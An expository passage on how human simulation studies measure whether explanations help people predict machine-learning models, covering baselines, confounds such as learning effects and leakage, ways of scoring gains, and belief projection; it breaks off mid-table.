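# Confounds and design choices in human simulation studies of explanations

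## What does a human simulation study measure?

A human simulation study is an experiment in which people predict the outputs of a machine-learning model. Researchers mostly run such studies to test whether explanations help people understand the model. Models rarely come with a readable account of how they work, and explainable AI researchers have developed many methods for supplying one, such as heatmaps over images, short rules and paragraphs of reasoning. In a simulation study, some people get the explanation and others do not, and the researcher compares how often each group's predictions match the model's outputs.

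Later studies usually trace the idea to Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They complained that researchers judged interpretability by some version of "you'll know it when you see it". Researchers often declared a whole class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models, and then optimised within that class. They also often inferred from a system's success in some application that people must be able to interpret it somehow.

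Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the alternatives by how much of the real situation they keep. A researcher can watch doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, which is the most direct test and the most expensive. A researcher can also compute a proxy such as sparsity without involving people, which is inexpensive but useful only if someone has already shown that the proxy tracks what people can use. They placed simulation between these two, among experiments in which lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. They added that any human experiment needs careful design to limit confounding factors.

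### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Suppose a bank has a classifier that reads loan applications and outputs "approve" or "reject". In forward simulation, a participant reads an application (income of £32,000, two missed payments) and predicts the classifier's output. The prediction is right if it matches the classifier, "regardless of the true output", as Doshi-Velez and Kim put it. If the classifier rejects somebody who would have repaid, the right prediction is "reject", even though the true label (the correct lending decision) is "approve". Simulation accuracy is the share of items where the participant's prediction matches the model's output.

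In counterfactual simulation, the participant first learns that the classifier rejected this application and may also read an explanation. The researcher then changes the two missed payments to zero and asks what the classifier outputs now.

In the 2017 version of this second task, people had to say what must change for the model to give a desired output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead asked people to predict the model's output on edited inputs, because predictions are easier to collect in bulk than people's own edits. Their version is now the usual one, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the task the same way. This version also suits models that answer in words. For example, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, change the question "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" to ask about a sports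 car.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) formally defines the counterfactual task. A person sees an input *x*, the model's output on it and an explanation, and forms a mental model *h*. For a new input *x′*, *h*(*x′*) is the output the person infers the model would give, or a special value meaning "I cannot tell from this". Many studies remove that option and make every trial a forced choice, so participants who cannot tell must guess.

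### Why prediction counts as evidence of understanding

A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) argue that people readily call such a model interpretable because a person can remember the rule and work out the output for any input. They generalise that we understand the rules a model uses if we can apply them to predict its output correctly. The inputs must be new, since anybody can memorise old answers without learning a rule.

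This standard has advantages over two other ways to evaluate explanations. Asking people whether they find an explanation convincing is not enough, because a person can agree with the evidence that a heatmap highlights even when the model relied on something else. Automatic faithfulness scores estimate how closely an explanation reflects the model's actual computation, but they don't measure whether people can use the explanation. Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a model's parameters would be perfectly faithful, but no one could use it.

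One objection to simulation studies is that people can copy a process without understanding it. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) makes this objection with the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who produces fluent Chinese replies by following a rulebook and understands none of them. There is some evidence that this happens in practice. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught people to predict a simulated classifier's outputs and afterwards asked them what pattern it used. Among the 51 people who had fully correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 80% of the test items correctly. Only 12 of those 23 named the right pattern; nine named a wrong one and two named none. Baer and colleagues note that part of the gap may come from the difficulty of putting an abstract pattern into words.

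The objection works against the view that prediction is the same as understanding. It is much less effective against Baer and colleagues' weaker claim that prediction is a minimal requirement for understanding. Simulation accuracy measures one ability that people who understand a model normally have. A person who scores highly may still be unable to explain the model, repair it or judge whether its decisions are fair.

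### The parts of a study

The experiment by Baer and colleagues is a convenient specimen, because its parts are simple and it lacks one that most studies need.

The study used a fictitious model. The researchers generated wandering curves, placed a peak or a valley somewhere in each, and presented the resulting label, Class A or Class B, as an AI's decision. This let them know what drove each decision and kept out participants' priors, meaning their existing beliefs about the task or the model. Most studies use a real trained model and have neither advantage. The explanation was a heatmap over the curve, marking the stretch that decided the class. In some conditions, the researchers shifted the heatmap so that it overlapped only 85%, 70% or 55% of the decisive stretch.

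In the learning phase, each participant predicted how the AI would classify 20 curves and saw its actual classification after each one. In the test phase, they predicted 20 more without feedback. The heatmap stayed on the screen throughout. It showed where to look but not whether the feature there was a peak or a valley, so participants still had to read the curve.

The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to the four levels of heatmap correctness. Mean simulation accuracy was 69% with fully correct heatmaps and 52.5% at the lowest level of correctness. Guessing would give 50%. The difference shows how correct heatmaps compare with incorrect ones, but not how much a heatmap adds over no heatmap, because everyone had one.

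To measure how much explanations help, a study needs a no-explanation baseline, which is the simulation accuracy of people who see the same examples and model outputs without the explanations. Colin and colleagues included this baseline group and another group that received a control explanation, a heatmap of what stands out to the eye in the image, computed without using the model. Comparing the two groups shows whether people do better merely because they have a heatmap to look at.

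The last part is the score. Hong and Roth subtract accuracy without explanations from accuracy with them, whereas Colin and colleagues divide accuracy with explanations by accuracy without them. Two explanations can tie on one score but differ on the other. For example, a rise from 60% to 70% and a rise from 80% to 90% are both gains of 10 points, but the ratios are about 1.17 and 1.13.

### The explanations that researchers test

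An attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. LIME, one of the best-known methods, queries the model on many altered copies of an input, fits a simple linear model to the outputs and displays its weights. For the rejected applicant, it might show a large negative weight on missed payments and a small positive one on income. Saliency maps show attributions for images by colouring the regions that mattered. Many use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly.

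Anchors gives a rule instead of weights. For example, the rule might be that the model rejects applications with two or more missed payments with high probability, whatever else they contain. This rule gives no information about applications with fewer missed payments. A prototype explanation shows our applicant the earlier applicant whom the model treats as most similar to him.

Language models can also write their own explanations in prose. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, call these rationales and define them as free-form textual justifications of a prediction. Hong and Roth test chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before answering, and post-hoc rationales, which it writes to justify an answer it has already given. Both can read well and still misdescribe the computation that produced the answer. Hong and Roth use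 simulation because an unfaithful rationale might still help people predict the model, and a simulation study can detect that help without first establishing whether the rationale is faithful.

(Poché and colleagues themselves use language models in place of human participants, since human studies cost so much. Whether an explanation that helps a language model also helps a person is a separate question.)

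### The quantity wanted, and its rivals

What a researcher wants to know is the difference in simulation accuracy that the explanation alone causes. Imagine one person sitting the same session twice, fresh each time, with the same examples and the same test items, once with explanations and once without. Subtract the second score from the first and average over people:

*effect = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it, all else equal*

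Nobody can go through both conditions without having already seen one of them, so every real study only approximates a comparison of the same person starting fresh in each. A between-participant design randomly assigns different people to the two conditions, which makes the groups alike on average. A within-participant design puts the same people through both, which removes differences between people, but the condition they see first can affect how they do in the second.

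The effect is always specific to the population, items and task studied. Baer and colleagues recruited people with at least a bachelor's degree, so their figures describe how people with that education read the kind of curves they were shown. Hong and Roth found that rationales improved prediction, but the size of the gain depended strongly on how they had altered the questions. A claim such as "LIME adds ten points" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who the participants were, which items they saw and what they were asked to do.

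A confound is anything other than what the explanation conveys about how the model works that raises or lowers accuracy more in one condition than in the other. This definition includes leakage, where an explanation reveals the model's output on a test item without conveying how the model works. The explanation does cause the resulting gain in accuracy, but this is not the gain the study is meant to measure.

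In a hypothetical study, forty people read 16 past loan applications with a classifier's outputs, then predict its outputs on 20 new applications. They average 12 correct predictions, or 60%. They then reread the same 16 applications, now with an attribution beside each, and predict the outputs for the same 20 again. This time they average 14 correct, or 70%. The researcher reports that attributions improve simulation accuracy by 10 percentage points.

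The same gain could appear even if a software fault had filled every attribution with random numbers. Suppose the classifier rejects everyone with two or more missed payments, a rule that anybody could find from the outputs alone. No participant notices it on the first reading, but all of them do on the second. Four of the 20 test applications depend on this rule. Participants guess on those four in the first round and get two right on average, then get all four right in the second. Their accuracy rises by two out of 20, or 10 points, although the attributions contributed nothing. If another 40 people had re-read the examples without attributions, they would have gained the same 10 points, and the difference between the groups would have been zero.

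The culprit in this story is a learning effect, a change in accuracy that comes from practice, feedback or repeated exposure. Others could have produced the same figure:

- leakage, if the attributions had also accompanied the test applications;
- participants judging for themselves who would repay, if the second test had used new items on which the classifier made fewer errors;
- greater care in the second round, simply because there was something new to look at;
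- regression to the mean, if the researcher had kept only people with poor first scores, some of whom had merely been unlucky.

Each of these effects inflates the measured benefit, but effects like these can also hide a real one. Suppose sound attributions raise participants' scores by 10 points, but the second round comes at the end of a long session and tiredness lowers scores by 10. The researcher finds no change and concludes that the attributions are useless.

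Some design features hide an explanation's benefit without being confounds, because they affect both conditions alike. Suppose people already predict the classifier correctly on 19 of the 20 applications without an explanation, because their own judgments of who is a bad risk match its outputs. No explanation can then raise their accuracy by more than five percentage points, and a comparison group does not remove this limit. The estimate is correct for those 20 applications, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how the explanation would affect predictions on applications where people needed help.

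## How well can people predict a model without any explanation?

People can often predict a model's outputs fairly well without an explanation. They may know the right answer and expect the model to give it, or they may have seen enough of its outputs to notice patterns. A simulation accuracy of 70% therefore means little until we know how well people would have done without the explanation and how well a simple rule would have done.

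### Reference points for a score

In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), 149 people predicted whether a classifier would label photographs as baseball or not baseball. Participants judged three blocks of 20 photographs and saw the classifier's output after each prediction. In the last two blocks, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours, the photographs closest to it on a map of the classifier's internal features, while a control group saw only the photograph. In the final block, the control group correctly predicted an average of 12.8 of the 20 outputs, and the group with neighbours 14.3.

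Whether 14.3 out of 20 is a good score depends on the baseline. Guessing at random between two outputs gives 10 on average, so both groups beat chance. Always naming the classifier's most common output also gives 10 here, because the researchers chose photographs on which it output each category equally often. This strategy can score much higher on less balanced items. For example, if a lending classifier rejects 80% of applicants, someone who always answers "reject" scores 80%.

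The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs, so a person who can recognise baseball and always assumes that the classifier is right would score 14. The group given the neighbours scored only 0.3 photographs higher, so by that standard the neighbours look nearly worthless. The control group scored below 14, even after 40 rounds of feedback.

Compared with the control group, though, the neighbours added 1.5 correct predictions, or 7.5 percentage points, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be luck. The control group saw no explanation, so only this comparison shows whether the neighbours helped. The always-right rule tests whether the help was worth much. People who saw the neighbours scored about as well as they would have if they had assumed the model was always right.

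Better-than-chance predictions are weak evidence that an explanation helped. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) argues that a correct prediction should not be credited to the explanation if the predictor could have guessed it from the input alone.

People's unaided guesses also follow patterns. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people judge where else a language model will succeed after seeing it get something right or wrong. These judgements were consistent enough for software to predict, but not always accurate. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models of the time, such as GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. A participant without an explanation therefore still has expectations about the model, and predictions based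 on them can be less or more accurate than a simple rule.

### What people learn from watching the model

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) measured several of these reference points in one experiment, then compared people who were given explanations with people who had practised without them. The model did visual question answering (VQA), picking one of 1,000 possible answers to a question about a photograph. It is long obsolete, but an observer could learn patterns in its answers. For example, when asked the colour of a small object, it might just name the dominant colour in the picture.

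The researchers collected 28,000 responses from 280 online workers. Each worker made predictions about a single question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What time is it?", across 100 photographs, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Nobody took part twice, because they would have carried over what they had learned about the model. During practice, some workers got feedback after each prediction, showing what the model had actually done and a running score. Nobody got feedback during the test.

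In one task, failure prediction, workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Guessing "correct" every time would score 58.29%. Workers without feedback scored 62.66%, so their intuitions about the model's weaknesses added about four points. Feedback added another 13.09 points, which brought accuracy to almost 76%.

The other task was to name the model's exact answer. A random guess among 1,000 answers is right 0.1% of the time. Always guessing "no", the model's most common answer, scores 13.4%, and guessing its most common answer to each question scores 31.43%. Workers without feedback scored 21.27%. They had little way of knowing which answers were most common, and many of the questions didn't fit the photograph. For example, a worker might have to predict what colour the model would give for an umbrella that wasn't there. The researchers had paired questions with photographs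 at random, and they cite an estimate that about 79% of such pairs are irrelevant.

After 50 rounds of feedback, workers' accuracy on this task was 51.11%. Always guessing the model's most common answer to the question would have scored about 31%, so the workers had evidently also learned how the answer varied with the photograph. For "What time is it?", they learned that the model gives answers like "daytime" instead of a clock time, and they noticed which scenes went with which answer. For "How many people are there?", they realised that the model counted badly and based its answers on the general layout of the scene.

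If a paper reported a simulation accuracy of 30% for this model with some new explanation, that would be 300 times chance, more than double the score for always saying "no", and nine points better than people who had never seen the model answer. But it would also be slightly worse than a lookup table with seven entries, one for each question in the study, and 21 points worse than people who had only watched the model answer.

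Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested three explanations:

- a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, with the answers themselves left out;
- attention maps, which highlight the parts of the photograph and the words of the question that the model weighted most;
- Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heatmap for the model's most confident answer.

Some workers received feedback and saw explanations, either throughout or only during practice. Others received no feedback and saw explanations only in the test. None of these groups differed significantly from the matching group without explanations in either task.

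*It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), an earlier and longer version of the paper, had only two people per question in each condition of the feedback comparison. A modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed, but the effect of feedback was large enough to detect. The earlier version also tested another way of showing unexplained examples, using montages of photographs to which the model had given the same answer. People trained on these reached 41.6% on the exact-answer task, against 51.1% with feedback. "The same examples without explanations" can therefore describe different baselines, and here the choice changed accuracy by almost ten points.

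People who practised on 50 examples with feedback predicted the model about as well without attention maps as with them. Without the feedback-only group, the study would have compared people who had practised with both maps and feedback to people who knew nothing about the model. The people who had practised would have done roughly 13 points better at predicting failures and roughly 30 points better at predicting exact answers. The paper could then have wrongly concluded, from accurate numbers, that attention maps more than double people's ability to predict what a model will say.

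### Headroom, ceilings and floors

Headroom is the difference between the no-explanation baseline and the highest attainable accuracy. Too little headroom causes a ceiling effect, as with the loan classifier, whose decisions people predicted correctly on 19 of 20 applications without an explanation.

The highest attainable accuracy is often hard to know. The VQA model always gave the same answer to the same photograph and question, so in principle somebody could have predicted its failures perfectly. In practice, the best automatic failure predictor that Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained reached 81%, with access to the model's probabilities for all 1,000 answers. A VQA researcher scored 80% in a short informal trial. If about 81% is the realistic limit, people with feedback were only about five points below it, and explanations could not have added much. This reasoning does not apply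 to the exact-answer task, where people with feedback still got nearly half the items wrong.

The explanation can also be the limiting factor. A network trained only on the model's top five confidence values predicted failures with 61.43% accuracy, barely above the 58.29% for always predicting "correct", so the bar charts probably contained little that anyone could have used. A network that combined the question with Grad-CAM heatmaps reached 73.14%, compared with 65% for one that combined the question with ordinary image features. The heatmaps therefore seem to have contained some useful information that people did not extract. Chandrasekaran and colleagues offer the machine scores only as context, and these networks had far more training examples than the workers did.

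A low average gain is not always a ceiling effect. In Hong and Roth's human study, explanations raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, with almost 39 points of apparent headroom. But an average can hide ceilings on some of the items. Some follow-up questions were near-paraphrases of the original, and participants got these right by assuming that the model would repeat its answer. The explanation merely confirmed what they had already guessed. (Hong and Roth also blame limited headroom for the smaller gains of the stronger of their two language-model judges.)

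The opposite problem is a floor effect, where the task is so hard that people do badly with or without the explanation. Workers who had never seen the VQA model's answers did not know that "daytime" was one of them, and they could not learn this from a heatmap over a photograph. Explanations did not help these workers name the model's exact answers, but this is weak evidence against the explanations. The result for workers who received feedback is better evidence, because they had already learned the model's vocabulary.

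### Three ways to score a gain

Suppose one explanation raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, and another, in a different study, raises it from 85% to 92%. Which helped more?

| Measure | Formula | 50% to 60% | 85% to 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | after − before | 10 points | 7 points |
| Ratio | after / before | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| Share of headroom | (after − before) / (1 − before) | 0.20 | 0.47 |

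The explanation that raises accuracy from 50% to 60% produces the larger difference and ratio, but a much smaller share of headroom, the fraction of errors it removes. Out of 100 predictions, wrong ones fall from 50 to 40 in that study, a drop of one fifth, and from 15 to 8 in the other, a drop of nearly half.

The ratio favours studies with a low baseline. It cannot exceed 1 / before, so an explanation that makes every prediction correct scores 2.0 from a baseline of 50% but only 1.18 from a baseline of 85%. The Utility score of Colin and colleagues is a ratio of this kind.

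The share of headroom has the opposite bias, giving more weight to changes from a high baseline. A gain of one percentage point from a baseline of 95% scores 0.20, the same as a gain of ten points from 50%. Random variation is magnified in the same proportion. Losses from a high baseline also count for more, so a fall from 90% to 80% scores −1.0, compared with −0.2 for a fall from 50% to 40%. A participant whose baseline was already perfect has no score because the denominator is zero, so it is safer to average accuracy over people before dividing.

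Measuring gains in raw points or as shares of headroom can change what an experiment seems to show. In the study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, feedback helped more than twice as much with exact answers (29.84 points) as with failures (13.09 points), but as shares of headroom the gains are nearly equal (0.38 and 0.35).

The plain difference is still common in recent papers, including *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). It has the clearest practical meaning, the number of extra correct predictions per hundred. The share of headroom is more useful for comparing results with different baselines, as long as those baselines are not close to the ceiling. Researchers should report accuracy both before and after the explanation so that readers can calculate whichever measure they want.

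### A normalised gain in use

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the share of headroom, which they call Normalized Simulatability Gain. They tested the explanations that 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, give for their own answers. For example, a model might read a patient's profile, predict whether the patient has heart disease and explain why. Another language model, the predictor, then predicts the first model's answer for a patient whose profile differs in at most two features, both with and without the explanation. The researchers drew 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets and averaged the accuracy of five predictors. No people took part, so the results illustrate how the measure behaves but don't show how much a person would gain.

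Explanations raised average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. That is 11.0% to 36.5% of the headroom, the gap between accuracy without explanations and 100%. Some models rank differently depending on which measure is used. Gemini 3 Pro's explanations raised accuracy from 71.62% to 79.68%, and Gemini 3 Flash's raised it from 74.63% to 82.44%. Pro's gain is larger in points (8.06 versus 7.81), but Flash's is a larger share of the headroom (30.8% versus 28.4%). The confidence intervals overlap on both measures, so neither ranking is strong evidence of a real difference.

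Normalising does not remove the effect of who is predicting. The predictor with the lowest baseline, Qwen3-32B, went from 65.0% to 76.9%, while the one with the highest, Gemini 3 Flash, went from 79.4% to 84.2%. The gains of 11.9 and 4.8 points work out at about 34% and 23% of the headroom. Headroom therefore accounts for only part of the gap. The stronger predictor may already have inferred for itself some of what the explanations contained. (The comparison is rough, because Gemini 3 Flash made predictions for far fewer pairs.)

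The formula also treats 100% accuracy as attainable, which is false if a model sometimes answers the same question differently. Mayne and colleagues checked this by sampling two models' answers repeatedly and scoring an ideal predictor that always names the most frequent answer to each question. This predictor could close only 77.8% of the gap between baseline accuracy and 100% for Qwen3-32B, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The two models' explanations score about the same on the published measure, at 35.6% and 34.9%, but as a share of the attainable improvement, they score about 46% and 38%.

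The "before" score matters at least as much. In the main experiment, the predictor saw the model's original answer even without an explanation. The researchers then tried a baseline without that answer, using only the Qwen 3 family. Explanations from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had the lowest gain of all 18 in the main experiment, but the highest in the family with this weaker baseline. Qwen3-0.6B gives almost the same answer to everything, so a single output reveals a lot about its behaviour. With the weaker baseline, the gain attributed to the explanation includes what the output alone would have shown, much as the effect of feedback in the VQA study would have been attributed to attention maps.

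In a more demanding comparison, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. These borrowed explanations produced most of the benefit. For the GPT-5 models, they closed 31.7% of the headroom, compared with 35.9% for the models' own explanations. Across the five families, a model's own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

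## Are participants predicting the model or solving the task themselves?

In the comparison by Mayne and colleagues, explanations borrowed from another model gave most of the help that a model's own explanations gave, even though one model's explanation cannot describe how a different model works. This may be because models tend to behave in similar ways. It may also be because a good explanation helps the predictor work out the right answer, which is usually a good guess at what an accurate model will output. Human participants who know nothing about a classifier can likewise score well in a simulation study by solving the classification task themselves.

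### What a person scores by ignoring the model

Suppose a classifier has two possible outputs and is right on a share *a* of the test items. A participant ignores it and answers the task. Let *p* be the participant's accuracy on the items the classifier gets right, and *q* their accuracy on the items it gets wrong. With only two outputs, the participant matches the classifier whenever both are right or both are wrong:

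*simulation accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − q)*

Suppose the bank's loan classifier is right about 90 of 100 applicants, and a loan officer is right about 95% of the applicants it judges correctly and 95% of those it misjudges. Her judgments match the classifier's for 86 of the 100, so her simulation accuracy is 86%. If the two make similar mistakes, such as trusting high salaries even from jobs that are about to end, she might be right about only a quarter of the applicants the classifier misjudges, but still 95% of the rest. Her simulation accuracy would then rise to 93%, although she still knows nothing about the classifier.

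An explanation can therefore raise the officer's accuracy by only 14 points at most in the first case and seven in the second. In the first case, most of that possible gain comes from applications where she would have to predict a decision she believes is wrong.

Task knowledge can also inflate the measured benefit of an explanation. Suppose the participants are less expert and judge 75% of applicants correctly, whether or not the classifier does. Their simulation accuracy is 70%. They then see attributions that highlight missed payments. This reminds them that people who miss payments tend to default, so they judge 90% of applicants correctly and their simulation accuracy rises to 82%.

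Participants would have gained the same 12 points from a note about missed payments written by somebody who had never heard of the classifier. The gain could also appear if the attributions were false. If the classifier really relied on postcode, participants who judged applicants better would still agree with it more often, because its outputs are mostly correct. A no-explanation baseline doesn't solve this problem, because it subtracts what people already knew about the task but not what the explanation taught them or brought to mind.

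The two kinds of gain produce different patterns of results. People who have become better at the task match the classifier more often where it is right and less often where it is wrong. In this example, the share of its errors that they match falls from 25% to 10%. People who have learned how the classifier works should match it more often in both cases. A single accuracy figure hides this difference, so researchers should report accuracy separately for items the classifier gets right and items it gets wrong.

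### Belief projection

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) reported accuracy this way. Participants saw a photograph and two category names, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and predicted which one ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, had chosen. They got no feedback. The researchers picked photographs so that the classifier was wrong on twice as many as it got right.

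A control group saw only the image to be classified. Another group also saw four example images, two from each category, with saliency maps over all five images. A person who recognised every object and always expected the classifier to agree would predict all of its correct outputs and none of its errors.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect task-solver who ignores the model | 100% | 0% | 33% |
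| No explanation (76 people) | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
| Examples and saliency maps (66 people) | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |

Participants in the control group were following a strategy that worked well on one kind of item and badly on the other. Random guessing would give a similar overall accuracy, but it would also give 50% in both of the first two columns. Yang and colleagues call the strategy belief projection, meaning that people who know nothing in particular about the classifier expect it to classify as they would.

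The explanations weakened this habit. Participants caught more of the classifier's errors but missed a few more of its correct outputs. Because the classifier was wrong on two thirds of the photographs, the net gain was about five points. If it had been right on two thirds of them, the same two changes would have cancelled out. Some of the improvement may also have come from general suspicion, if participants learned that the classifier errs often but didn't learn when it errs.

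The explanation's saliency maps helped people spot errors in familiar categories. Most people can tell a barn from a flagpole, so they notice when the map highlights the weathervane instead of the building. Its example images helped people predict the classifier's correct outputs in unfamiliar categories. Yang and colleagues had expected this, since examples can clarify a distinction that people know only vaguely, such as the one between a Yorkshire terrier and a silky terrier.

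That second benefit may reflect little understanding of the classifier. Two labelled photographs of each breed teach participants to recognise the breeds, and photographs from a dog book might have helped as much. A participant who can name the breed correctly can assume the classifier will give the same answer, and that prediction will be right whenever the classifier is.

Three of the same researchers later turned belief projection into a quantitative theory. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people interpret a saliency map by comparing it with the one they would have drawn themselves. Suppose the choice is between "toaster" and "quill". A participant starts with a prior about which one the classifier chose. On seeing the map, the participant in effect asks, "Is this where I would have pointed if I were calling it a toaster, or a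 quill?" The answer shifts the prior by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. With two categories, the theory reduces to:

*odds of quill after the map = odds before × exp[λ(s₁ − s₂)]*

Here *s₁* measures how similar the displayed map is to the one people draw to justify "quill", *s₂* does the same for "toaster", and λ sets how strongly people respond to the difference. If a participant initially gives "quill" a 20% chance, the odds are 0.25. Similarities of 0.7 and 0.3 with a λ of 5 multiply those odds by about 7.4, raising the chance of "quill" to roughly 65%.

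The test used 89 photographs, 59 of which the classifier got wrong. The researchers took the prior for each photograph from a group who predicted without maps. The similarities came from regions that other participants outlined as important for each label. The theory's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the responses of people who saw the maps, with λ as the only fitted number. Less psychologically plausible versions of the formula predicted the responses less well.

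If the theory is right, an explanation's effect depends heavily on whether it resembles people's own reasons. Suppose a classifier correctly outputs "toaster" because of the kitchen tiles in the background. A faithful map highlights the tiles, but nobody would have drawn that map for either label, so it barely changes participants' predictions. An unfaithful map that highlights the toaster matches the reason people would give for the label, so it pushes them towards the right prediction and would score higher in a simulation study.

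### What explanations can do without human intuitions

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, offer a vocabulary for separating these effects. They define three functions:

- the task decision boundary, *f*, which gives the true label for each input;
- the model decision boundary, *g*, which gives the model's output;
- model error, *z*, which equals 1 where *f* and *g* differ and 0 elsewhere.

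For the loan classifier, *f* gives the correct lending decision, *g* gives the classifier's output, and *z* marks the applicants it misjudges. Each person has their own approximation of all three functions. Simulation accuracy measures how well a person's approximation of *g* matches *g* itself. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers that tested explanations on people and found that every quantitative measure of understanding relates to one of these three functions.

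They then draw causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The applicant and *g* both have arrows into the classifier's output. The participant's prediction has arrows from the applicant and from the participant's intuitions about lending, but none from *g*, because the participant has no access to the classifier. An explanation computed from *g* adds the missing path, from the classifier to the explanation to the prediction. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that explanations can improve people's understanding of the model's outputs even if they have no intuitions about the task. This conclusion is an upper bound that assumes people use the information they receive rationally.

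Unaided participants can score above chance despite the missing arrow, because their predictions and the classifier's outputs both depend on the applicant. That common cause is enough to make the two agree most of the time, as with the loan officer's 86%. The diagrams show that an explanation *can* convey the model, but they don't show that a particular gain came from conveying it.

How serious the problem is depends on the task. In what the paper calls emulation tasks, such as recognising objects or sorting articles by topic, people know the right answers, often because human labels define them. This knowledge influences their guesses about the model's output, which is how belief projection occurs. In discovery tasks, such as predicting who will reoffend, people do not reliably know the right answer, but they still have opinions about it and can project those.

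The paper makes a stronger claim about a different situation, where people already see the model's output and want to know whether to believe it. Unless they bring intuitions about the task, an explanation computed only from the model cannot improve their judgment of the true label or of whether the model is wrong. The argument assumes that the model's output is already its best guess, so the explanation adds no information about the truth, and a person without intuitions can do no better than follow the output.

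Chen and colleagues illustrate both claims with an alien who knows no human language and watches a model sort articles by topic. An explanation highlights "basketball", and the alien learns that this string goes with the output "sports". The alien can now predict the model better, but it doesn't know what sports are, so it can't tell when the model has misfiled an article. A human reader could spot the error by recognising that the highlighted word is irrelevant or points to a different topic.

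Such intuitions can also be wrong. In one set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a sign that a review was fake. Paid writers had invented the fake reviews for Chicago hotels, and people who invent a visit tend to name the city instead of a street or neighbourhood. Most people would dismiss the model's use of the word as a mistake.

For a simulation study, the alien would be the ideal participant, because nothing it gets right can come from solving the task.

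### How much people's intuitions matter

Chen and colleagues tested the role of intuitions by asking 242 online participants to judge whether eight people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw each person's education level and age, along with an AI's prediction and an explanation naming the feature behind it. There was no real AI, so the researchers could combine predictions and explanations as they liked.

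They expected people to believe that income rises with both education and age, and that education matters more. On this view, a 25-year-old with a master's degree probably earns more than $50,000 and a 46-year-old who left after middle school probably does not. Of the 136 participants who saw the ordinary profiles, only 70 held all of these beliefs. The researchers looked at how often those 70 agreed with the AI:

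| AI's prediction | Feature highlighted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fits participants' intuitions | Education | 90.7% |
| Fits participants' intuitions | Age | 83.6% |
| Contradicts participants' intuitions | Education | 22.1% |
| Contradicts participants' intuitions | Age | 25.0% |

The first two rows isolate the effect of the explanation, since the predictions are the same and only the highlighted feature changes. An explanation that matched people's intuitions raised agreement by about seven points. Whether the prediction matched their intuitions changed agreement by around 60 points or more. Chen and colleagues point out that this larger difference is not evidence for the explanations, because people who ignored them entirely would have produced it too.

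The other 106 participants saw numbers labelled "feature A" and "feature B" in place of education and age. The researchers expected people without intuitions to defer to the AI, and they report that this group agreed with it 70.6% of the time, against 54.3% for the ordinary profiles. The paper's appendix contradicts the 70.6% figure. It breaks the same group's agreement down by type of profile, and all eight figures lie between 39% and 49%, which would put the group below the one that saw ordinary profiles. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the result from the ordinary profiles is safer to rely on.

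This experiment measured agreement with a prediction that people could see, so its percentages are not simulation accuracies. It does show how strongly people's own answers can outweigh an explanation. It also shows that researchers should measure people's intuitions rather than assume them, since nearly half of the participants did not have the intuitions that the researchers had thought natural.

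People have beliefs about AI systems as well as about the task. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, thought aloud while using an AI's predictions. Some overrode the AI because they felt sure of the answer or because the explanation relied on a feature they thought irrelevant. Others did so because they believed AI handles that sort of case badly. A participant in a simulation study might use the same belief to predict an error, and would sometimes be right even without an explanation.

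### Giving people a task they have never seen

One remedy is to use a task where expertise doesn't help, which puts participants in a position like the alien's. Baer and colleagues did this with the wandering curves described earlier, in which a single peak or valley decides the class. They left the axes unlabeled, and the random part of each curve produced peaks and valleys about as large as the decisive one, so no expertise would help anybody see which one mattered.

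The four groups differed only in how much of the highlighted stretch overlapped with the decisive one:

| Heatmap correctness | People | Mean simulation accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
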